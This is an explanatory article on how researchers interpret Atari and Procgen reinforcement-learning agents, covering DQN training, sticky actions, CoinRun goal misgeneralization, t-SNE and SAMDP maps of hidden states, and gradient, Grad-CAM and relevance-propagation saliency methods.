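# Feature visualization and saliency studies of Atari and Procgen agents

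## How does an agent learn a game from pixels?

Feature visualization and saliency mapping are methods for finding out what a neural network responds to. Feature visualization collects or generates images that strongly activate part of the network. A saliency map is a heat map over the network's input that shows how strongly each region affects a chosen output. Both methods were developed mainly for image classifiers, but since about 2015 researchers have also applied them to game-playing agents, which are networks that learn a video game by trial and error from the screen and the score. Most of the agents in these studies play games from either the Atari 2600, an early home console, or Procgen, an OpenAI suite in which a program generates every level at random.

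By 2020, some agents outscored humans across the standard set of Atari games. It is much less clear what such an agent has learned that lets it score well. Studies of this question rely on a few terms from reinforcement learning.

### Rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by reward, without examples of correct moves. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applies this setup to Atari games, with observations taken from the screen and the change in score as the reward.

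A game's state is everything that determines what can happen next. For an Atari game, this is essentially the console's working memory, which is just 1,024 bits. The agent's observation is the picture on the screen, which shows only part of this state. A single picture of Pong, for example, shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities of actions. To compare policies one needs a measure of future reward, and the usual one is the discounted return:

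$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. The value function gives the expected return from the current state under the policy, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

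Suppose the ball is approaching in Pong and the agent can move up or down. If it moves up, it returns the ball and wins a point (+1) two steps later. If it moves down, it misses and the opponent scores (−1) one step later. If we ignore the rest of the game and set $\gamma$ to 0.9, the Q-value of moving up is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, and the Q-value of moving down is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9. For a policy that moves up 80% of the time, the value of the state is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × (−0.9), or about 0.47.

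(Real discount factors sit much closer to 1. At 0.999, a common choice for Procgen games, a reward 500 steps away keeps about 61% of its worth; at 0.9 it would count for practically nothing.)

### One frame through a DQN

A deep Q-network (DQN) predicts the Q-value of every action from pixels. An Atari frame is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide. Preprocessing turns it grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the three frames before it, so the network receives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values. Stacking shows the network which way a ball is moving, since a single frame shows only its position. However, two objects that differ only in hue can look the same in grey.

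Three convolutional layers come next. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of learned weights, across its input and records how strongly each patch matches. The responses keep the layout of the screen, so a strong response in the top left of the layer means that the pattern was in the top left of the picture. In the architecture that became standard in 2015, the filters measure 8 by 8, then 4 by 4, then 3 by 3, and the grid of responses shrinks to 20 by 20, then 9 by 9, then 7 by 7. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) used this architecture for agents from seven training algorithms. A layer of 512 units then takes in the whole grid at once, so its units no longer correspond to screen positions. The last layer outputs a predicted Q-value for each joystick action, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest one.

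The network's weights start out random, so its early predictions are useless. Training improves them using the Bellman equation, under which the Q-value of an action should equal the immediate reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best action at the next step. Suppose that in the Pong example the network outputs 0.5 for moving up. The agent moves up and gets no reward, and the network's highest output for the next observation is 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The prediction was 0.31 too low, so training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the square of that error. Over millions of frames, these updates spread the effect of a reward back to the Q-values of the moves that led to it.

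Several additions make this work. The agent takes some random actions so that it tries moves its current predictions would rule out. It does this almost always at first and 10% of the time later. It also stores its experience and trains on random samples of it, because consecutive frames are too similar to learn from in order. The 2015 version computes its targets with a second copy of the network that is updated less often. Training sets every positive reward to +1 and every negative reward to −1, so large and small rewards of the same sign count equally.

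The smaller 2013 network had two convolutional layers and kept the same architecture and settings for all seven games. It beat all earlier methods on six of them and a human expert on three. Each game needed its own training run, and according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

The training error measures only how well the network predicts the score, not whether it recognizes balls, paddles or submarines. Any pattern in those 28,224 numbers that improves the prediction will lower the error, even if the pattern is tiny. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) gives the example of Seaquest, a submarine game in which surfacing refills the air supply if the submarine has picked up a diver and loses the player a life if it has not. A few pixels show whether a diver is on board, and therefore whether the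 agent should surface.

### Actor and critic

Many of the agents in later studies instead have two outputs on top of shared layers. Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network with this design in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. One output, the actor, is the policy, which gives a probability for each action. The other, the critic, is a single number that estimates the value function.

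After a few steps of play, the algorithm subtracts the value the critic predicted from the return the agent obtained. The difference estimates the advantage of the action, and training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with a positive advantage. In the Pong example, the state was worth about 0.47, so moving up has an advantage of 0.81 − 0.47 = 0.34 and moving down has an advantage of −0.9 − 0.47 = −1.37. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most Procgen agents, is also an actor-critic method, and it limits how far one update can change the policy.

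An actor-critic network's policy and value estimate can depend on different things in the image. A prize coming into view may raise the value estimate without changing the agent's next move. In a DQN, the same prize can likewise raise every action's Q-value without changing which action the agent chooses. Interpreting a saliency map therefore requires knowing which output it explains.

### Why an Atari agent can memorize

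Nearly all Atari research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a platform from 2013 that lets a program send joystick moves to a console emulator and read back frames and scores. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) reports that ALE was still the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning as of October 2026. Part of its appeal is that professional developers wrote the games for human players, so no researcher could tailor them to a favourite method.

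The Atari console had no source of randomness, and in the original ALE each game starts from the same state and responds to the same inputs in the same way. An agent can therefore score by memorizing a sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this problem with a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every history it has been through and replays the best one found so far, with an occasional random move to look for something better. It does not generalize from one picture to another.

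Machado and colleagues' remedy was "sticky actions", where the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the new one with probability 0.25 at every time step. A script of ten changes of direction then has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of running exactly as planned. They trained both kinds of agent for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores of the last 100 games.

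| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders until sticky actions made the timing unreliable, and then its scores collapsed in every game tested. DQN's scores barely changed, which is decent evidence that it was reacting to the screen and not replaying a memorized sequence of actions. Sticky actions have since become common practice, and the software framework in *Dopamine* (2018) enables them by default.

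Evidence that an agent reacts to the screen does not show that it has learned more than the few screens it sees repeatedly. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) raised this objection, that Atari agents "perpetually encounter near-identical states", and introduced Procgen in response.

### Procgen and CoinRun

Procgen has 16 games in the style of Atari titles. A program generates the layout, artwork and enemy positions for each level, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Each observation is a 64-by-64 colour image, usually not stacked with earlier frames. The networks tend to be larger than those used for Atari, because the small Atari architecture almost completely failed to train on such varied levels.

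To imitate the ALE, Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels. When the researchers mixed in random levels, performance fell so far that the agents had evidently learned almost nothing about the game in general. Even when training levels were drawn at random, agents needed as many as 10,000 of them to close the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar levels.

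CoinRun, the oldest of the Procgen games, appears most often in interpretability work. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and moving enemies to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even at 16,000. Random levels make it hard to memorize a route, but they don't remove regularities that every level shares, such as the coin's position at the far right.

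### What games allow a researcher to do

A game has few objects, and a researcher can often read their positions directly from the game's memory. Researchers can also replay a game, erase a sprite from a frame, or change a rule and run the same agent again. By contrast, nobody has a full list of what an image classifier might have picked up on, because a photograph can contain anything.

Changing the rules of an Atari game used to be difficult, because the source code is proprietary and the original programs are in the console's assembly language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses HackAtari, a tool that changes a game by overwriting chosen memory cells while it runs. HackAtari offers more than 224 variations across 33 games, including a version of Pong in which the opponent stands still whenever the ball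 is travelling towards the agent. For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 of the games from scratch as open code, with the objects exposed and the rules editable. An agent can train on 100 million steps of a JAXtari game in under an hour on one graphics processor. The copies behave like the originals in training but are not exact. Some rule changes are also not fair tests, because they change the best strategy.

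### Detecting, depending and pursuing

Studies of game-playing agents examine what the network detects, what its output depends on, and what the agent is trying to do, three questions that are easy to confuse.

Such and colleagues found a unit in the third convolutional layer of a Seaquest agent that responded strongly to image patches containing submarines. This is good evidence that the network represents submarines, but it doesn't show whether the agent would steer differently without that unit, because networks can encode information that has little effect on their actions.

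The direct way to establish whether an agent depends on part of its input is to change that part and see whether the output changes. In Pong, the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height, and Blüml and colleagues explain that agents come to rely on it. Hiding the opponent or altering its movement lowers the agent's score, even though the ball is still visible. Saliency maps of Pong agents can mislead because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play.

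An agent's goal depends on what it brings about across many situations, including ones where different goals would lead to different behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to optimize when conditions change. They trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place, then tested them on levels with the coin somewhere else. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. That behaviour fits more than one goal, such as moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end, and it took further experiments to favour moving right.

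Scores alone can fail to show which goal an agent has learned. In a later run of the same test, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. An agent may also miss the coin because it plays badly on unfamiliar levels, rather than because it is pursuing a different goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for that possibility by also measuring performance on levels where the true goal and the substitute coincide.

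On ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that runs right can earn the same score. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's behaviour improved greatly when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

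## What does a map of a DQN's hidden states show?

For every frame, a DQN's last hidden layer produces 512 numbers, called activations, from which the network computes all its Q-values. If two frames produce nearly the same activations, the network treats them as nearly the same situation. Researchers therefore reduce the activations to a two-dimensional map, with one dot per frame, and look for groups of dots.

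### How t-SNE draws a map

The usual tool is t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding (t-SNE), a method from 2008 that tries to keep neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out how it works. For each point $x_i$, the algorithm converts the distances to all other points into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{g_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} g_{ik}}, \qquad g_{ij} = e^{-D_{ij}^2/(2\sigma_i^2)}$$

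Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between points $x_i$ and $x_j$ in the original data. Points near $x_i$ get a high probability, and distant ones get almost none. The algorithm chooses each width $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This number is a setting called the perplexity, and studies of Atari agents have used 30. Averaging $P_{j|i}$ and $P_{i|j}$, then dividing by the number of points, gives one affinity $P_{ij}$ per pair.

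The algorithm then scatters dots on a plane and computes affinities $M_{ij}$ between them, this time in proportion to $1/(1+d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance on the map. It gradually moves the dots to reduce the mismatch $\sum P_{ij} \log (P_{ij}/M_{ij})$. Since the sum weights each pair by $P_{ij}$, it rises much more when the map separates two similar hidden states than when it distorts the distance between two dissimilar ones.

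The formula for the map has a longer tail than the one for the data. Before normalization, a bell curve of width 1 drops to 0.01 at a distance of about 3, while $1/(1+d^2)$ falls that low only at about 10. Moderately dissimilar points therefore end up far apart, which prevents crowding in the map but also widens the gaps between groups.

DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN included maps of this kind for Space Invaders. Frames that look alike mostly landed together, but so did some frames that look different, when the network predicted similar future reward for them. The output layer only multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds them up, so nearly equal activations always produce nearly equal Q-values. But very different activations can also produce the same Q-value, so the network didn't have to give these different-looking frames similar activations. Their closeness on the map is therefore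 some evidence that training had discarded visual differences that don't matter for reward. Another map combined two hours of the agent's play with 30 minutes of a human's. The two sets of dots had a similar structure and overlapped, so the network's representation was evidently not limited to frames from its own games.

### Three Atari games, coloured by hand

Zahavy and colleagues developed such maps into a method for studying a policy. They ran trained DQNs on Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man and recorded 120,000 frames per game, along with the 512 activations for each frame. They reduced the 512 activations to 50 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then used t-SNE to reduce those to two dimensions, or three for plots with arrows from each frame to the next.

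They then coloured the dots by quantities extracted from the game, such as the ball's position, the oxygen level or the number of bricks left. A viewer could click a dot to see its frame and step backwards or forwards through the game. t-SNE doesn't use these quantities to place the dots, so a region of uniform colour means the activations carry information about that quantity or something correlated with it.

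In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball can destroy bricks from above. Three clusters on the map contained frames of the agent digging on the left, and they differed in the ball's position and direction. Once play entered these clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was open, and the value estimate rose as the last bricks blocking the tunnel disappeared. Play then passed through a single narrow point on the map into four other clusters, separated mostly by whether the ball was above or below the bricks.

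One of those four came from a bug in the emulator that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these frames the same high values as frames with a finished tunnel. Zahavy and colleagues took this as a sign that the representation follows the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. This is suggestive, but the ball's position above the bricks is also visible in the pixels.

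The Seaquest map was divided by oxygen level and by whether the submarine carried a diver. With a diver on board, the agent kept shooting until oxygen reached a critical level, then surfaced to refill. This sequence had two entry regions, depending on the oxygen level when the agent picked up the diver, and one exit. In a separate refuelling cluster, the agent surfaced before oxygen ran low. The map also helped explain the agent's poor score of about 5,000, compared with roughly 100,000 for human experts. Having a diver available or on board did not raise the value estimate, the agent never collected more than two of the six divers needed for the bonus, and saliency maps suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies.

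In Pac-Man, the clusters corresponded to stages of the agent's route. The agent went for the bonus brick at the bottom left, then those at the top right, bottom right and top left, and collected each at a characteristic time. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that it had learned a policy based on location. But the agents in this line of work played in a deterministic emulator and made only about 5% of their moves at random, so games could closely resemble each other. A map of such games will show a route whether the agent is responding to the maze or repeating a learned sequence of moves.

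The maps were also useful for debugging. In Pac-Man, frames with a bonus box worth 100 points had low value estimates because training had clipped that reward to 1, the same reward as an ordinary brick. The first frames of each game, which the preprocessing pads with blank images, appeared in separate zones of the map and had wrong value estimates. Zahavy and colleagues suggested padding with copies of a real frame instead.

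### From clusters to a semi-aggregated MDP

Reading a map by hand is slow and depends on the reader's judgment, so Zahavy and colleagues automated it with a semi-aggregated Markov decision process (SAMDP). A Markov decision process describes a game by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. An Atari game has far too many states to draw, so an SAMDP treats each cluster of frames as a state. Its actions are "skills", which are stretches of play from when the agent enters one cluster until it reaches another.

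The procedure describes each frame by three numbers, its two map coordinates and the DQN's value estimate, all rescaled to the same mean and spread. It then groups the frames with a variant of K-means. Standard K-means assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. It ignores the order of the frames, so a single odd frame can jump to another cluster and back. The variant assigns frame $t$ to the centre $\mu$ that minimizes the distance over a window of neighbouring frames:

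$$\sum_{s=t-w}^{t+w} \|x_s - \mu\|^2$$

Suppose two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, and five consecutive frames lie at 2, 3, 6, 3 and 2. Only the middle frame is closer to 10 than to 0. With $w = 2$, the sum of squared distances over the five frames is 62 for the centre at 0 and 242 for the centre at 10, so the middle frame is assigned to the centre at 0, like its neighbours.

The next step is to estimate transition probabilities by counting how often the agent moves from one cluster to another. If it leaves cluster A 50 times, going to B 40 times and to C 10 times, the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. The length $k$ of a skill is the average number of steps it takes, and its reward is the average discounted reward over those steps. The procedure leaves out visits shorter than two steps and transitions with a probability below 0.1. These probabilities describe how one agent plays, not what the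 game allows. Transitions can also look random when both the game and the agent are deterministic, because one cluster may include situations that the agent handles differently.

The model then gives each cluster a value. By the Bellman equation, this is the reward collected on leaving the cluster plus the discounted value of wherever the agent arrives, so for all clusters together

$$v = r + \gamma^k P v, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad v = (I - \gamma^k P)^{-1} r$$

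where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma^k$ stands for discounting each transition by the length of its own skill. Zahavy and colleagues print a plus sign in place of the minus. With two clusters that always lead to each other, a reward of 1 per skill, skills of 10 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, each cluster should be worth 1 + 0.904 + 0.818 + …, or about 10.5. The minus sign gives that figure and the plus sign gives 0.53. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since they report that the model's values closely matched the DQN's own.

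The result depends on the number of clusters, for which they tried 15 to 25, and on the window size $w$, from 1 to 7. They ranked the candidates on four criteria:

- Value error is the size of the difference between the model's values and the DQN's average estimates in each cluster, relative to the size of the DQN's estimates.
- Inertia is the sum of squared distances from frames to their cluster centres, which is low when clusters are compact.
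- The intensity factor is the ratio of transitions that leave clusters to transitions within them, which is low when the agent stays in each cluster for a long time.
- Entropy, $-\sum_i |C_i| \sum_j P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$ with $|C_i|$ the number of frames in cluster $i$, is low when each cluster has few likely exits.

They took the top few candidates from each of the four rankings and lengthened the lists until one candidate appeared in all of them. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, inverted the intensity factor and looked for high values, which amounts to the same preference. They also found that wider windows make the agent's stays longer but the clusters looser.

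For Breakout, the chosen model recovered most of what the researchers had found by hand, including the tunnel. Some clusters were much clearer than others. An early version, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), reports one Breakout cluster with a single main exit and an average image that clearly showed the left tunnel being dug, while two others had many exits and blurred average images.

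As a statistical check, the team built 10,000 models from randomly assigned clusters, and none beat the chosen model. This check is very easy to pass. With 20 random clusters, two consecutive frames would fall in different clusters about 95% of the time, so any grouping that kept similar frames together would easily do better. The value error is also an easy test, because the DQN's value estimate is one of the three numbers used to form the clusters.

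In a more demanding test, the "eject button", Baram and colleagues computed one set of transition probabilities from the agent's best games and another from its worst, then followed new games on the map. They stopped a game once its transitions looked more like those of the bad games. Across 60 games, the games they let finish averaged 400 points in Breakout, compared with 293 for all games. The averages were 6,780 and 5,641 in Seaquest, and 241 and 230 in Pac-Man. The scores rose because the average left out the agent's worse games, not because the agent played better, although Baram and colleagues present the figures as a performance gain. The test shows that movement between clusters helps predict how a game will end, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. They did not compare it with a simpler warning sign, such as a drop in the DQN's own value estimate.

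### Did the network learn a hierarchy?

Zahavy and colleagues concluded from this evidence that DQNs learn a hierarchy of skills, each with its own start and end, without being trained to do so. The network would have something like a "dig the tunnel" routine and a "keep the ball above the bricks" routine. The maps are consistent with this conclusion, but also with much weaker ones.

Bergam and colleagues proved that the strength of clusters in the original data cannot be inferred from a t-SNE map. In the formula for $P_{j|i}$, adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. Squared distances of 1 and 4 therefore give the same map as squared distances of 101 and 104, although one point is twice as far away as the other in the first case and the two are almost equally far in the second. They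 used this to construct an "impostor" of a real data set on 2,638 cells, with far weaker clusters but practically the same map. The impostor keeps the order of each point's neighbours, so the map is a better guide to which frames are most alike than to how sharply the groups are separated.

Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the rest, and in their experiments it often absorbed distant outliers into ordinary clusters. A rare and strange game state could therefore go unnoticed. These problems also affect the SAMDP, because its clusters use the map coordinates. Baram and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they identify depend on how they grouped the frames and are "impaired by the artifacts of the clustering method used."

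Even if the clusters are real, they may reflect the game more than the network. Consecutive frames differ by only a few pixels, so almost any smooth function of the screen will give them similar activations and place them close together on a map. The game also has its own phases. In Breakout, broken bricks do not return until the next wall or the next game, so a tunnel stays open until then. This produces a one-way passage between clusters even if the agent has no digging routine and only reacts to the ball frame by frame. The habit of digging on the left does come from the agent, but a simple tendency to hit the ball leftwards could account for it. To tell a digging routine from this tendency, one could refill the tunnel mid-game by editing the game's memory and see whether the agent goes back to digging.

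The map alone doesn't show whether a cluster affects what the agent does. The DQN chooses its action based only on the differences between Q-values, which are weighted sums of the layer's activations. Breakout has four joystick actions, so these differences depend on at most three directions in the 512-dimensional activation space, and a change confined to the other 509 leaves the action the same. The map reflects whatever varies most in the layer, so two clusters can be far apart because of differences that have no influence on the current move. Those differences may still matter to training or to the overall value estimate. Testing whether a cluster matters for behaviour would require an intervention, such as shifting the activations from one cluster towards another and checking whether the action changes.

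### Mapping the game's memory to compare agents

Maps of activations also cannot be used to compare two agents. Each training run starts from different random weights and ends with its own representation, so the 17th unit in one network does not correspond to the 17th unit in another. Such and colleagues instead applied t-SNE to the console's 1,024 bits of memory, which mean the same thing whichever agent is playing, and embedded the games of many agents in one map.

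For Seaquest they compared A2C, an actor-critic method; Ape-X, a stronger relative of DQN; and evolution strategies (ES), which improves a network by trying random changes to its weights. The dots for A2C and ES covered similar regions, while those for Ape-X covered a separate one. Videos of the agents supported this, showing A2C and ES settling into the same mediocre behaviour.

In a separate check that did not use t-SNE, Such and colleagues trained an image classifier to predict from a single frame which algorithm was playing. In Seaquest, it most often confused A2C, ES and a genetic algorithm with one another. This result agrees with the memory map, which makes the map more trustworthy than most t-SNE plots. But the map shows where agents go, and two agents could visit the same states while relying on quite different parts of the screen.

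### Clusters in Procgen agents

Atari games mostly have a fixed background, and frames from the same situation look nearly identical. Procgen's varied levels make it easier to tell whether a network groups situations by meaning or by appearance. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024) studied grouping by meaning, which they call semantic clustering, in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*. In slides on the work, Zhang and colleagues object that t-SNE maps made after training are hard to reproduce because they change with the random seed and the number of frames.

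t-SNE can also miss clusters that exist. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents data sets from several fields with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show at any perplexity.

Zhang and colleagues responded by building the clustering into the agent. They added a module that compresses the network's features to a few dimensions and sorts them into clusters during training, so nobody has to run t-SNE afterwards or group the dots by hand. The final version, *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2025), appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In the slides, Zhang and colleagues describe clusters that persist over time and correspond to short behaviours, such as "making small jumps".

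Zahavy and colleagues studied agents trained without this module. The module trains an agent to form clusters, so finding clusters in that agent shows that a network can be organized this way, but it doesn't show that ordinary agents are.

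## How can one compute which pixels an action depends on?

A saliency map scores each pixel in a frame by its effect on a chosen output of the network. It therefore shows which parts of a frame matter, while a map of hidden states shows only which frames the network represents similarly. Researchers have defined "effect" in several ways, and the definitions can give quite different maps for the same network and frame. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts the methods into those based on gradients, perturbations and attention. Attention maps mostly come from networks built to produce them, but the methods below work on agents that were trained in the ordinary way.

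### Gradients

The simplest measure of effect is a derivative: if pixel $x_p$ became slightly brighter, how much would the output $f$ change? The full list of these derivatives is called the Jacobian, and the saliency map shows their sizes:

$$S_p = \left| \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_p} \right|$$

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, can compute the derivatives for all 28,224 of a DQN's input values in one backward pass. Producing the map therefore takes little more computation than running the network once.

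Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to Atari. Their dueling network is a DQN whose upper layers split into two streams. One stream outputs a number $V(s)$ for the value of the state, and the other outputs an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each of the $N$ actions. The network then combines them:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big( A(s,a) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a'} A(s,a') \Big)$$

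They drew one map from the derivatives of $V$ and another from the derivatives of the highest advantage.

A derivative only describes very small changes. Suppose a unit computes $\max(0, x - 0.5)$ from a pixel with brightness 0.2. The derivative is 0, although a ball that raised the brightness to 1 would raise the unit's output to 0.5. (Integrated gradients, a method that researchers later used on a CoinRun agent, reduces this problem by averaging derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one.)

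The maps are also noisy. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) compared several gradient methods on four agents in Breakout and Seaquest, and judged plain gradients very poorly suited to debugging. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) make the more basic objection that the image change that raises an output fastest is usually a faint pattern across many pixels, which the game would never display.

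Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by altering the backward pass. Most units in these networks apply the function $\max(0,z)$, known as ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation lets a derivative through such a unit if $z$ was positive and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks the derivative if it is negative:

$$g_{\text{in}} = \begin{cases} g_{\text{out}} & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } g_{\text{out}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

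Guided backpropagation aims to keep only the features that the network detects and that push the output up. Rosynski and colleagues got their clearest maps this way, with highlights that persisted over most frames of a video, and they took this as an answer to Greydanus and colleagues. The answer is only partial because they judged the maps by eye and the result is no longer the derivative of the output. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units, and for each unit of brightness one raises the output by 3 and the other lowers it by 3. The true derivative is 0, but guided backpropagation gives 3.

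Grad-CAM measures effects at a hidden layer instead of at the pixels. Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019), in *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, adapted it to the policy output of an actor-critic agent. Let $L^k_{ij}$ be the response of filter $k$ at position $(i,j)$ in the last convolutional layer, and let $h^a$ be the network's raw score for action $a$. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives for each filter over all $Z$ positions, then uses these averages to weight the responses:

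$$\alpha_k^a = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial h^a}{\partial L^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map}_{ij} = \text{ELU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^a L^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The version for image classifiers uses ReLU, which sets negative sums to 0, whereas ELU maps them to values between −1 and 0. Suppose two filters have average derivatives of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their responses are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.8. Where they are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0 and ELU into about −0.45.

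Grad-CAM also needs just one backward pass, but its maps are coarse because the last convolutional layer of a standard DQN has a 7-by-7 grid, so each cell covers about 12 by 12 pixels of the frame. Rosynski and colleagues got better results from the first convolutional layer. Even with that layer, the maps did not highlight Seaquest's oxygen bar or the collected divers, and they were often inverted, with the background highlighted and the objects dark.

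The averaging step may be part of the cause, because it assumes that a feature means the same thing everywhere on the screen. This is roughly true of a dog in a photograph, but in Pong the paddle should move up if the ball is above it and down if the ball is below. If the derivative of "up" with respect to a ball-detecting filter is +1 in the top half of the grid and −1 in the bottom half, the average is 0 and the ball does not appear on the map.

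### Relevance propagation

Gradients show what would change an output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead divides up the output that the network actually produced. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to its own value, such as the Q-value of the chosen action. Each unit $k$ in layer $l+1$ then shares its relevance among the units $j$ that feed it. If $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the share that passes from $k$ to $j$, then

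$$R_k^{l+1} = \sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k}, \qquad R_j^{l} = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

The conservation rule keeps total relevance constant from layer to layer, so the scores of all the pixels add up to the Q-value. For a DQN, the result is a block of 4 × 84 × 84 scores, with one map for each stacked frame. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) computed these maps for its Atari agents.

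The conservation rule leaves open how a unit splits its relevance. A common choice, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. If $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$ and $w_{jk}$ is its weight into unit $k$, then

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z^+_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z^+_{j'k}} R_k^{l+1}, \qquad z^+_{jk} = \max(0,\, w_{jk}a_j)$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 3 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −1. The positive contributions add up to 4, so the inputs get relevances of 2.25, 0.75 and 0.

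In *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Huber, Schiller and André wanted sparser maps for people without a machine-learning background. Their argmax variant gives all the relevance to the input with the largest contribution, so the split in the example becomes 3, 0 and 0. They use this rule only between convolutional layers. They keep the $z^+$ rule for the fully connected layers and the final step to the pixels, because using argmax throughout would leave only a few isolated pixels.

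Either version takes one forward and one backward pass but requires access to the network's weights and a rule for every type of layer. For dueling networks, Huber and colleagues had to add a rule that divides the Q-value between the two streams in proportion to their positive parts.

The $z^+$ and argmax rules both satisfy conservation but can disagree, so conservation does not guarantee that a map is correct. In one frame of Space Invaders, the $z^+$ map highlighted most of the aliens and all of the obstacles that shelter the player's cannon, while the argmax map highlighted only the aliens on the outline of the formation. Huber and colleagues concluded from the argmax map that the agent wasn't using the obstacles, but that map alone would be weak evidence, because argmax would also hide an obstacle that contributed almost as much as an alien. They point out that showing only the top 1%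 of $z^+$ scores has a similar effect, but a cut-off that worked for Space Invaders hid the player's character in Ms. Pac-Man.

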